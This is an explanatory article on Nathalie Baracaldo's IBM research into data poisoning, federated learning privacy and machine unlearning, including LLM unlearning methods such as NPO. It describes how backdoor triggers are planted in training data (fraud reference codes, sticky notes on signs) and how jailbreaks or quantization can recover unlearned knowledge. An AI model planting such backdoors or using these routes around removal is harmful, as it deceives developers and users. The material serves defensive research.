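# Nathalie Baracaldo on machine unlearning and AI security at IBM Research

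## Who is Nathalie Baracaldo, and what risks does she see for companies that use AI?

Nathalie Baracaldo is a computer scientist at IBM Research who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Someone can therefore influence a model by tampering with its training data, and may learn something about that data by querying the trained model. Baracaldo has worked on both problems for most of her career. More recently she has also worked on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove a chosen capability or the influence of chosen data, without fully retraining it.

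IBM Research lists Baracaldo as manager of AI Security and Privacy Solutions, senior research scientist and Master Inventor, an IBM distinction for contributions to its patents. Nearly all her technical results come from papers with several authors. She has said much less in her own name, mainly in a 2020 interview and a handful of talks.

### Career

Baracaldo earned undergraduate degrees in computer science and industrial engineering, and then a master's, at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Meet Nathalie Baracaldo, Ph.D. in IS*. She told Howell (2020), in *Nathalie Baracaldo, IBM Research*, that she had hesitated between finance and information security until a bank internship that involved both led her to choose security.

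For her doctorate at Pittsburgh, completed in 2016, she built machine learning models to detect insider attacks, in which people misuse access that an organisation has given them. When she presented the work, some listeners asked about privacy, a fair question because such systems also monitor loyal employees. She cites those questions as one reason for her later interest in training useful models without exposing the data behind them.

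Baracaldo did two internships at IBM's Almaden Research Center in San Jose, first on cryptography and then on cloud security, which led to a permanent research job there. She proposed a project on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers manipulate models and how defenders can stop them. Her other main focus was federated learning. As the work grew, she came to manage a group of specialists in machine learning, security, privacy and computer systems.

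By February 2023 she was applying the same concerns to foundation models, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT. In *Dean's Spotlight Lecture Series Welcomes Back IS Alumna*, Beresheim (2023) reports her telling a Pittsburgh audience that to secure an application "you need to make sure that the machine learning pipeline is secure". She also said that companies are reluctant to disclose how they train their models because they fear giving away trade secrets or harming their reputation. Her publications have since moved towards unlearning. The bibliography page *Nathalie Baracaldo* on csauthors.net lists at least 82 papers between 2011 and 2025, and several of the 2025 titles concern unlearning in language models.

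### A fraud model shared by four banks

Suppose four banks want a model that flags fraudulent payments. Each has seen only some of fraudsters' tricks, so a model trained on all their records should do better than four separate ones. But the banks cannot simply pool their records. In *IBM Federated Learning*, Ludwig, Baracaldo and colleagues (2020) describe this problem among real financial institutions, which cooperate against fraud and money laundering but cannot share transaction data because of regulation and secrecy.

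Federated learning offers a way around the obstacle by letting several parties train one model through shared model updates while each keeps its raw data. Usually, a central computer called the aggregator sends each bank the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each bank trains the model on its own payments and sends back the changed weights. The aggregator merges the four replies into a new model and sends it out for the next round.

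The aggregator can merge the values with a plain average or with one that counts parties with more data more heavily. Suppose three small banks each return 0.2 for a particular weight, and a large bank with as many payments as the other three combined returns 0.6. The plain average is 0.3, and the average weighted by number of payments is 0.4. The aggregator repeats this for every weight in every round and doesn't see the payments themselves.

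Baracaldo's main concern in the 2020 interview was data poisoning, or tampering with training data to damage or steer the resulting model. She distinguished two aims an attacker might have. One is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. For example, a corrupt employee at one of the banks could add a few thousand fraudulent payments to the training data, all with the same odd reference code, and label them as honest. The model would learn to treat payments with that code as honest. It would still pass its tests, because ordinary test payments do not carry the code, and the employee's accomplices could later attach the code to any fraudulent payment. Baracaldo called this attack "particularly worrisome" because it lets somebody cause errors at will in a model already in use, perhaps in critical infrastructure.

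The trigger can be simple. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs accurately but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit sign.

In what Baracaldo calls a performance degradation attack, the attacker instead tries to make the model useless. Her example was a network of connected devices whose owner collects readings from many sources and cannot trust all of them. In the bank case, an attacker could mislabel payments until the model raised so many false alarms that nobody could use it. Unlike with a backdoor, the banks would notice the problem in ordinary testing, but they would not learn which records caused it and would still have no working model.

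She spoke more briefly about privacy leakage. IBM Research's post *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, about version 1.4 of that software, describes one such attack, membership inference, in which an attacker with access only to a trained model works out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. If the training data came from patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Other attacks estimate a missing detail of a known record, such as a salary, or reconstruct what a typical training example looked like.

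Federated learning does not remove this risk. Baracaldo called it a "privacy-by-design paradigm" in the abstract of a talk at the University of Pittsburgh's *ISP AI Forum*, but she was more cautious in a paper with Ludwig and others. Membership inference works against federated models as it does against other models, and the messages that parties exchange during training may also reveal information about their data. Some federations therefore add encryption or differential privacy, which uses noise to set a mathematical limit on what an output can reveal about any one record.

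Suppose one of the four banks withdraws and wants its customers' data removed from the model. Its raw records never left its own computers, so no one else has a file to delete. But the data has influenced the model's weights, and that influence is hard to subtract because, after the first round, the other three banks began each new round of training from an average that already included the departing bank's contribution.

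The remaining banks could throw the model away and train a new one from scratch without the fourth bank's data. This is exact unlearning, the standard against which researchers judge methods that need less computation. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the banks would have to do it again each time a bank left. Approximate unlearning uses less computation by updating the existing model to try to imitate the result of exact unlearning, but researchers have to measure whether it has succeeded.

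It would be simpler for the banks to continue training the model on the payments they still have, but this wouldn't guarantee that the fourth bank's influence is removed. Further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular task is called fine-tuning, and companies routinely use it to adapt models. Fine-tuning changes the weights, as IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* (2025) explains, but it starts from the old ones.

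Security, as well as privacy, is a reason to remove that influence. If the corrupt employee worked at the departing bank, the backdoor is still in the model. Somebody then has to find the poisoned records and also repair the model, which has already learned from them.

### Why companies differ from phones

Baracaldo told Howell that other companies working on federated learning had concentrated on smartphones. She thought their work was great, but said the assumptions and solutions become "very, very different" when the participants are businesses. The interview does not go into the differences, but Ludwig and colleagues discuss them in their paper, which appeared five months later.

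Every phone running the same app stores its data in the same format, but two banks, or two divisions of one bank, may record a payment in different ways, and somebody has to reconcile the formats before they can train a model together. Companies also sit behind firewalls, and getting permission to open a network connection can take a long time. Their data scientists already work with particular software libraries and rarely also know distributed systems and cryptography. The law may also forbid a company to move customer records out of a country, even between its own databases, so a single firm can need federated learning for its own data.

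The degree of distrust also varies. Data centres under one owner may have little reason to hide their updates from each other, while rival banks have good reason to and may not want even the aggregator to see them. The paper treats phones as similar to rival companies in this respect, since their data also belongs to many owners. The case for separate enterprise software therefore rests more on formats, networks and skills than on privacy.

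### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Two pieces of software have made this work available to users outside IBM. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free Python library that lets developers attack their own models and test defences. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the library's contents and the mathematics behind them. Baracaldo is the eighth of the paper's twelve authors.

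Most of that version concerns evasion, in which an attacker leaves the training data alone and slightly alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The library contains eighteen such attacks, along with defences, detectors and measures of how large a change a model can withstand. It has one filter against poisoning, activation clustering, which looks for poisoned examples by the patterns they produce inside the network.

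That filter is the part of the toolbox that most clearly came from Baracaldo's group. IBM introduced it in version 0.3.0, which it announced in 2018 at the security conference Black Hat USA. The toolbox paper lists three authors as working at Almaden, Baracaldo, Bryant Chen and Heiko Ludwig. Patent Leaderboard's *Nathalie Baracaldo Angel* lists the same three, with Biplav Srivastava, as inventors on a 2022 patent for automatically deciding whether an activation cluster contains poisonous data. InfoconDB's *Mathieu Sinn* credits Sinn and his team at IBM's Dublin laboratory with creating the toolbox as a whole.

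The filter needs the training data as well as the model. Each of the four banks can run it on its own payments, but the aggregator cannot, because it never sees them. The arrangement that protects the banks' privacy therefore also makes it harder to catch the corrupt employee, and Baracaldo's two main research subjects conflict here.

She is also connected to the toolbox through Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to develop defences that work against broad categories of attack. The University of Pittsburgh calls her the programme's primary investigator. That title probably refers to IBM's share of the work, because DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* credits researchers from five organisations, including Google Research and the University of Chicago, with the resources that GARD released. DARPA (2021)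 explained that ART originated outside GARD, which was working to develop it into a standard.

IBM donated ART to the Linux Foundation in 2020. By then the library also covered extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and the privacy attacks described above. The foundation's AI branch, LF AI & Data, now hosts ART, but IBM Research's project page, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, describes development as led by IBM's team. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19* acknowledges partial DARPA funding.

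pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* records about 1.9 million downloads and gives 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest version. Users should know that this version has a serious flaw of its own. According to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, one component loads files of model weights without a safety restriction, so that a malicious file can smuggle in arbitrary Python objects. The flaw scores 9.8 on a severity scale that ends at 10.

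### The IBM Federated Learning library

Baracaldo led the team that designed IBM Federated Learning, a more central role than she had in ART. The library provides software for both the aggregator and the parties. Each party has its own module that reads local data and converts it to the common format, so banks can take part even if they record payments differently. A data scientist can define a model in a library such as Keras or PyTorch and set up the federation mostly by editing configuration files.

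It also handles models that have no weights to average, such as decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. To build a tree, the aggregator requests counts from each bank of the honest and fraudulent payments that have a certain feature. It adds up the counts, calculates which question would best separate fraud from honest payments, adds that question to the tree and requests the next set of counts. The banks do only light arithmetic, whereas they do most of the computing for a neural network.

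The library includes more cautious ways of merging updates when some parties may be hostile. One takes the median of each weight instead of the average. If three banks return 0.2 and a saboteur returns 60, the average jumps to 15.15 while the median stays at 0.2. But the median can also ignore honest updates, because a bank with unusual customers can look much like an attacker. In the earlier example, it would have ignored the large bank's honest 0.6.

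The 2020 paper lists a command for a party to register to join, and others to start, stop, evaluate and save. None of them removes a party's past contribution from the model. Baracaldo and other researchers later worked on this problem under the name "federated unlearning".

IBM has since wound the product down. The library's public code is licensed only for non-commercial and experimental use, and IBM directed commercial users to Cloud Pak for Data and its cloud service. On 25 July 2025, IBM deprecated the federated learning feature in the cloud service and scheduled its removal for 10 September. IBM also deprecated the feature in the version that customers install themselves, starting with release 5.1.2, and said removal would follow. IBM no longer lists federated learning among the tools in Watson Machine Learning, the service that once included it.

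## How do her methods detect poisoned data, protect private data and erase one participant?

IBM has retired its federated learning product, but researchers still test and build on methods that Baracaldo and her colleagues published between 2018 and 2022. These include a filter for poisoned data, a way to train on private data and a procedure for erasing one participant from a shared model. Baracaldo co-authored all three papers but was not the lead author of any of them.

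### Activation clustering

A network with a backdoor gives a poisoned example the same answer as a clean one, but for a different reason. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that uses this difference. One test used the earlier example of stop signs with sticky notes, labelled as speed limits. A trained network classifies a real speed limit sign by the features of speed limit signs, and a doctored picture by the features of a stop sign plus the note. The answer is "speed limit" both times, but the activations, the numbers that the network's artificial neurons produce along the way, are different.

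The method assumes an attacker who can change some training examples and their labels but cannot touch the training process or the finished model. The defender needs no data known to be clean, whereas some earlier defences needed at least 10,000 trusted images for a simple digit-reading task. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. Adding earlier layers made detection worse, probably because they respond to simpler features.
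3. Sort the recorded activations by the class that the network predicted.
4. Compress each example's activations to ten numbers with a technique called independent component analysis, because distances between points become less informative when each point has a great many coordinates.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every example to the group with the nearest centre.
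6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The fastest check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while digit classes with 15% poisoned data split 85 to 15. A second check, the silhouette score, measures how well two clusters fit the data, but some poisoned classes scored no higher than clean ones.

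The most reliable check required the most computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the omitted examples. The network mostly gives honest examples their original label and poisoned examples the class they really came from. The defender divides the number of examples that match their label by the number that fall in the most common other class, and treats a result below 1 as a sign of poison. For handwritten zeros, the ratio was 0.01 when the class was poisoned and 15.18 when it was clean.

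Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Clustering the network's activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with only 58.6% for clustering the raw images. The method made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. In the film reviews, the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of positive reviews labelled as negative.

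The filter still worked on a class with natural subgroups, which could have confused it. When the group merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, accuracy stayed at 99.9%. They reasoned that training had never required the network to tell a 7 from an 8 within the merged class, but had required it to tell both from a 4.

A defender who has found the poisoned examples can also repair the model by correcting their labels and continuing training on those examples alone. This took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. For each digit, test error on clean and poisoned examples together fell from between 31% and 35% to at most 1.6%. The repair is a simple form of approximate unlearning that requires the poisoned examples to be identified first.

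Detection is less reliable when poisoned examples make up a large share of a class. It is also less reliable when a subtle trigger leaves poisoned and clean examples with similar activations, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains.

The method is now an established baseline. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines it with another filter for medical images. In five runs on 4,708 images from a clean pneumonia dataset, the clustering raised no false alarms. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's documentation page for *art.defences.detector.poison* still includes the method, with a warning about its limitations.

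The near-perfect scores from 2018 are weak evidence of performance on larger systems. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested over 73% of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in a thousand classes. The reviewers then tested 16 defences, not including activation clustering. On ImageNet-1K, all but one either left the backdoor working or badly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

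### What poisoning defences cost

A filter that catches poisoned data can still do harm if it also discards clean examples. Clean data also splits into two clusters, so a false alarm could lead the defender to delete a legitimate minority of a class. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues, 2022) examined how often defences cause such harm. Baracaldo led the team of twelve authors.

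They evaluated several defences, some that filter the data and others that change how the model trains. They measured resistance to poisoning and proposed a metric for harm to subgroups within the data. Many of the defences improved security but reduced fairness, and the group recommended including the metric in standard evaluations. The following year they published a version about deep learning models (Baracaldo, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023).

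Armory, a software package for testing defences, includes metrics that address the same question. Armory's *Poisoning* (2022) attributes them to the poisoning group of GARD, the DARPA programme in which Baracaldo took part. A separate model first divides each class into typical and unusual examples. The software then compares how often the filter removes each kind:

filter bias = share of typical examples removed − share of unusual examples removed

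Suppose a dataset has 900 ordinary pictures of stop signs and 100 of faded or snow-covered ones. If a filter removes 9 of the ordinary pictures and 20 of the unusual ones, its bias is the difference between the two removal rates, 0.01 − 0.20 = −0.19. A bias of zero would mean equal treatment. The model trained on the remaining data may then do worse on snowy signs, even though its overall accuracy barely changes. A second metric subtracts the trained model's accuracy on unusual pictures from its accuracy on ordinary ones.

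Research has since broadened from the side effects of one defence to conflicts between several. A deployed model needs protection against security, privacy and fairness risks at once, so *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) studies how to combine defences without weakening any of them.

### Private training with less noise

Encryption can hide the updates parties send during training, but not what the finished model reveals when used. Differential privacy limits both leaks, but if every party adds enough noise to protect its own update, the combined noise can ruin the model. In *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2018), Truex, Steinke and colleagues used encryption to reduce the noise each party has to add.

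Suppose ten banks are building a decision tree, and the aggregator needs the number of fraudulent payments made at night. Suppose also that hiding any one payment requires random noise with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 9 payments.

With differential privacy alone, the aggregator reads each bank's count, so each bank must add the full amount of noise. The variances of independent noises (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, so the total has a variance of 10 × 81 = 810 and is typically wrong by about 28 payments.

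In the hybrid method, each bank adds less noise to its count and encrypts the result. Paillier encryption lets the aggregator add encrypted numbers without reading them, so it can combine an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 5 into an encrypted 8. The banks hold shares of the decryption key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt the total. Because the aggregator sees just the total, the banks' noise only has to be large enough when added together.

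The formula for the variance of each bank's noise is

S²σ² / (t − 1)

where S is the most that a single record can change the answer, σ sets the amount of noise for the chosen level of privacy, and t is the minimum number of parties that the group trusts not to collude. Differential privacy alone requires the full S²σ², which is 81 in the example. If the banks trust all ten members, t is 10, and each adds noise with a variance of 81 / 9 = 9, or a standard deviation of 3. The total then has a variance of 90 and is typically wrong by about 9 payments instead of 28.

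The divisor is t − 1 because a bank knows its own noise and can subtract it from the total. A bank that does so still faces noise from nine others, whose variances of 9 each add up to the required 81.

The saving shrinks if the banks trust fewer members not to collude. If they count on only five, each bank adds noise with a variance of 81 / 4, and the typical error in the total rises to about 14. At t = 2 the saving disappears. The value of t also determines how many banks must cooperate to decrypt, which is n − t + 1 for n parties. That is six when t is 5, but only one when t is 10. If a group trusts every member and is wrong about one, that member and the aggregator could decrypt another bank's count, which would have only a third of the usual noise protecting it.

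Truex and colleagues also assume an "honest-but-curious" aggregator, which follows the agreed steps but tries to learn what it can from the messages. The guarantee does not hold if the aggregator cheats, for example by submitting one bank's count for decryption instead of the total. The guarantee also covers individual records, such as one customer's payment, but not facts about a bank as a whole.

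The group tested the method with ten parties training a neural network on MNIST. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. A smaller privacy budget ε means stricter privacy protection.

| Privacy budget ε | One holder has all the data and adds noise | Hybrid method | Each party adds full noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.723 |
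| 2 | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.937 |

The hybrid method's advantage is largest where privacy is strictest, and it grows with the number of parties. For decision trees trained on 12,960 nursery school applications, results were close to guessing when 25 parties each added full noise and worse than guessing with 100, while the hybrid method's accuracy held steady. In a third test, where the group trusted only half of its ten parties, the hybrid method scored 0.85 against 0.75.

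Encryption also adds computing time. Each model weight took about 0.001 seconds to encrypt and 0.007 to decrypt. For a network with 1.66 million weights, small by current standards, encryption would take each party about half an hour and decryption would take more than three hours per round if the computers processed one weight at a time. The group considered the added time manageable because computers can process many weights at once.

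An aggregator that receives only the sum of the banks' replies also cannot compute their median, which IBM's library offered as a defense against a malicious participant.

Later work pursues the same aim with different encryption. *HybridAlpha* (2019) replaced Paillier with a scheme that lets participants join or leave during training. Overhead is still the main obstacle. Fully homomorphic encryption allows more general calculation on encrypted data, but Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, describe it as too computationally demanding for small devices. In their design, each device uses a lighter conventional cipher and the server converts the result. Nguyen, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *A Privacy-Centric Approach*, pursue the same combination because computation and communication overhead limits practical use.

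### Erasing one participant

Noise and encryption do not remove the influence of a participant who leaves. FedEraser, an early method for removing it, has the server keep participants' past updates and use them to reconstruct the model without the departing participant. *Federated Unlearning* (2020) describes this as using more storage to gain speed. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid the archive in *Federated Unlearning*, because stored updates can themselves leak data. Their method gives the main task to the departing participant, which still has its own records.

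In ordinary training, a party adjusts the model to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. To unlearn, the departing party does the reverse and raises the loss on its own data. But the usual loss functions have no upper limit, so if the party simply continued, it would end up with something like a random model. The method therefore keeps the model near a reference point, the average of the other parties' models. In mathematical form, departing party i looks for weights w that

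maximise Fᵢ(w), subject to ‖w − w_ref‖ ≤ δ

where Fᵢ is its average loss, w_ref is the reference model and δ is the greatest distance allowed between the two lists of weights.

The departing party can calculate the reference model without seeing anyone else's update. In the earlier example of four banks, the plain average for one weight was 0.3 and the large bank's value was 0.6. If the large bank leaves, it multiplies 0.3 by four, subtracts 0.6 and divides by three to get 0.2, the average of the other three banks' values.

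The party starts from the reference model and takes small steps that raise its loss. If a step takes the model beyond the permitted distance, δ, from the reference model, the algorithm moves it straight back to that limit. Halimi and colleagues set δ to a third of the average distance between the reference model and ten random ones. The party sends the resulting model to the server after at most five passes through its data. The remaining parties then train from that model for a few ordinary rounds to restore its performance on their own data.

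The researchers tested the erasure by planting a backdoor. One of five parties added a 3 × 3 pixel pattern to 66% of its images and gave those images the same false label. No other party's data contained the pattern, so any response to it had to come from that party's data. On MNIST, after the erasure and one round of further training, the model gave the false label to 11.38% of images with the pattern and classified 95.3% of clean images correctly. Retraining from scratch needed more than five rounds to do as well. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, and on CIFAR-10, the results after erasure were also close to those of retraining.

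The method's main advantage is that it reduces communication. To reach 98.13% accuracy on clean MNIST images, the parties sent 167 megabytes of updates, compared with 453 for retraining, a 2.7-fold reduction. The largest reduction in the backdoor tests was 24-fold. In a second set of tests, which used mirror-reversed images from the departing party instead, the reduction was 1.8-fold on MNIST and at most 5.8-fold overall. The researchers did not measure computing time, though fewer rounds should reduce that too. Such savings matter to the parties that stay, because they do much of the remaining work and gain little from it.

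Removing a backdoor does not prove that the departing party's ordinary data is gone. A backdoor is a strong, artificial pattern that only one party has, whereas one bank's payments may look much like another's. Halimi and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of the reversed-image test because a model retrained without the departing party still classified 71.14% of reversed photographs correctly, about as many as normal ones. They could not tell from accuracy whether the reversed photographs had influenced the model. The same would be true of a bank with typical customers, because the model should still judge their payments well even after perfect erasure.

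The researchers also tried two membership inference attacks, which test more directly for traces of individual records. The attacks succeeded about as rarely as against a retrained model, but a stronger attack might have found more. The method offers no mathematical guarantee of erasure. Certified methods exist, but they typically don't cover deep neural networks because they rely on a simpler, convex loss, which has no local minimum worse than the global one.

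The procedure also relies on the departing party's cooperation. It is reasonable to expect this from a bank that wants its customers' data removed, but not from one that deliberately planted a backdoor and would have to erase it honestly.

Researchers still use the method and its backdoor test. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) follows the test and compares a newer algorithm with the method. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) plants a similar 3 × 3 pattern in MNIST. *f-FUM* (2026) uses the method as a baseline, and in its backdoor tests of erasing a whole participant, the older method's accuracy after unlearning was within about two percentage points of the new one's. Researchers have also begun to study whether erasure creates new leaks. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) reports that someone can still reconstruct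 data in federated unlearning from differences between gradients, the signals used to adjust a model's weights.

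## What does "Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models" argue?

The federated method of Halimi and colleagues works because the departing party can identify its own records. The developers of a large language model (LLM), which generates text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, can rarely list the records to remove. They train the model on vast amounts of web text, where the same fact may appear in thousands of places. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ask what unlearning should mean for LLMs and how to tell whether it has worked.

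Sijia Liu, of Michigan State University and IBM Research, is the first of fourteen authors from seven institutions, and Baracaldo is the fifth. Liu and colleagues posted the paper in February 2024 and revised it five times that year, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025. The paper is a review with recommendations and reports no new experiments. Its views are joint, so readers cannot tell which ones came from Baracaldo.

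### Data influence and capabilities

The paper defines LLM unlearning as efficiently removing the influence of a chosen target, and the capabilities that come with it, while preserving the model's performance on everything else. The target may be data or a capability. A newspaper that wants its articles removed from a model cares about their influence, and may not mind if the model can still describe the same events from other sources. A developer who wants a model to stop helping with weapons cares about the capability, and removing one document achieves little if the model learned the same thing from another. The paper argues that data removal is crucial for intellectual property, while capability removal is more practical for safety.

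When the goal is to remove a capability, the forget set (the examples that represent what the model should lose) need not come from the training data. One cited project tried to stop a model from producing Harry Potter content, whether it had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles.

Developers must also decide on the unlearning scope, the boundary between questions whose answers should change and those whose answers should not. The group gives the example of a model that should lose its knowledge of economics but keep its knowledge of econometrics. The two subjects overlap so much that it's hard to say where one ends, and the group complains that earlier work often left the boundary vague.

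### The objective

The review gives a common mathematical version of the problem, which its authors say may not be the only or best one. The developer looks for weights θ that

minimise average of ℓ(y_f | x; θ) over D_f + λ × average of ℓ(y | x; θ) over D_r

D_f is the forget set, and D_r is the retain set, which represents what the model should keep. In both, x is a question. The model should answer questions from D_f with the replacement y_f and questions from D_r with the ordinary answer y. The loss ℓ is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the retain set counts.

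In the TOFU benchmark, for example, researchers train a model on biographies of 200 invented authors and then try to remove some of them. One of the authors is Hina Ameen, a geology writer born in Karachi. Suppose the forget set contains a question about her name, with "I don't know" as the replacement answer, and the retain set contains a question about the capital of Pakistan. The table compares the original model with two possible updates. The probabilities are made up, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability.

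| Version | Probability of "I don't know" | Probability of "Islamabad" | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.61 | 4.71 | 25.7 |
| Gentle update | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 26.1 |
| Aggressive update | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 183.3 |

The best option is the one with the lowest total. When λ is 0, that is the aggressive update, even though it has ruined the answer about Pakistan. When λ is 1, it is the gentle update, and when λ is 200, it is leaving the model unchanged.

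The choice of replacement answer also matters. "I don't know" is honest, but the model may start refusing questions outside the scope of the unlearning. The Harry Potter project used generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", which the group criticises for blurring the line between unlearning and hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods. A developer can also push the model away from its old answer without specifying a replacement. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that the resulting behaviour is unpredictable and may involve hallucination.

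In their September 2026 survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues report that most optimisation-based methods still minimise a forget loss plus a retain loss, sometimes with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

The simplest way to push a model away from its old answers is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Halimi and colleagues did this while keeping the model within a fixed distance of a reference model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, without such a limit, a language model briefly resembles one retrained without the forget set, but soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish.

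They trace the collapse to the size of the steps. In ordinary training, the steps shrink as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1, because little error remains to correct. In gradient ascent, that probability approaches 0 and the steps stay large even after the model has lost the answer, damaging everything else that depends on the same weights.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), reduces the push as the old answer becomes less likely. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones. The forget loss is the average over the forget set of

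(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability that the current model gives the old answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive setting. Differentiating this loss gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods take the same step. With β at 1, once the old answer is a hundred times less likely than before, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the push has nearly stopped. With β at 0.1 it would still be 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

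In theoretical analysis, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly. On TOFU, older methods struggled to remove 10% of the data, while versions of NPO gave reasonable results when removing 50% or more.

### Why the authors distrust prompts and filters

In input-based methods, a developer adds an instruction or examples to the prompt, or has a separate program screen the questions, without changing the model's weights. This works even for a customer who can only send queries to someone else's model. The review cites a study in which prompting and filtering did about as well as fine-tuning.

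Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that such methods may not produce a truly unlearned model. A prompt changes the model's temporary activations, which they compare to working memory, but leaves the long-term memory in the weights unchanged. They also compare these methods to earlier defences against manipulated images. Some of those defences seemed strong only because they hid the signal that attackers were using, and better attacks defeated them. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, could similarly defeat an instruction or a filter.

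Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the prompt or the filter, which is a stronger argument than the one about jailbreaks. The jailbreak argument is weaker because the review also cites jailbreaks that recovered information after developers had changed the weights. It also cites a model that began to reproduce copyrighted text again after someone merely stored its weights at lower precision.

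### Changed answers and intact knowledge

The group's own formula falls short of its definition in a similar way. The definition requires removing the data's influence, but the forget loss measures only how likely the replacement answer is for questions in the forget set. A model trained to say "I don't know" whenever someone asks about a geologist from Karachi can score as well as a model never trained on text about Hina Ameen. The first model might still give her name if someone asked in Spanish. NPO has the same weakness, since a low probability for the old answer under one wording doesn't show how the model would respond to another. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression and state that refusal alone does not establish removal.

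Much of *Rethinking* concerns better tests of unlearning, because a model's answers can mislead. One test is comparison with exact unlearning, which means retraining the model without the data it should forget. This is too expensive for a large model, but TOFU offers a substitute. It uses biographies of fictitious authors that the original model has never seen, so researchers can train a fresh copy of that model on only the biographies it should keep.

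The group also wants evaluations to include hard cases from inside the scope, such as paraphrases, translations and multi-step reasoning questions, along with jailbreaks and checks after further training. Hard cases from outside the scope, like econometrics in the earlier example, show whether the developer removed too much. Evaluators can use membership inference attacks to look for traces of particular documents, but current attacks distinguish poorly between texts that an LLM did and did not train on, so a failed attack is weak evidence of removal.

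Later surveys repeat much of this agenda, partly because researchers have not completed it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists formal guarantees, unlearning across languages and resistance to relearning as open problems. Xu and colleagues also consider unlearning in products built around a model. A chatbot may keep a customer's details in a search index or a store of past conversations, and can still retrieve them after its developer has changed the model's weights.

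### WAGLE and the search for the right weights

Liu and colleagues see much promise in localization: finding the layers, neurons or weights that matter for the unlearning target and changing only those. They expect this to reduce both the computation needed and the damage to the model's other abilities. But Peter Hase, one of the fourteen authors, had already shown with other researchers that a popular technique for locating facts did not reliably predict which layers to edit.

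Baracaldo and two other authors of the review were among the six who tried a different approach later in 2024. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score every weight in the model by roughly

S = w × g_f − (1/γ) × g_r × g_f

where w is the weight's value, and g_f and g_r measure how fast the forget loss and the retain loss change when the weight changes. The first term estimates how much the weight matters for forgetting. The second allows for how the model would readjust to protect the retain set, and γ sets the balance between the two. If w is 0.5, g_f is 0.2, g_r is 0.5 and γ is 1, the terms cancel and the score is zero. The method ranks the weights by the size of their scores, positive or negative, and freezes those at the bottom. An existing method such as NPO then updates the rest.

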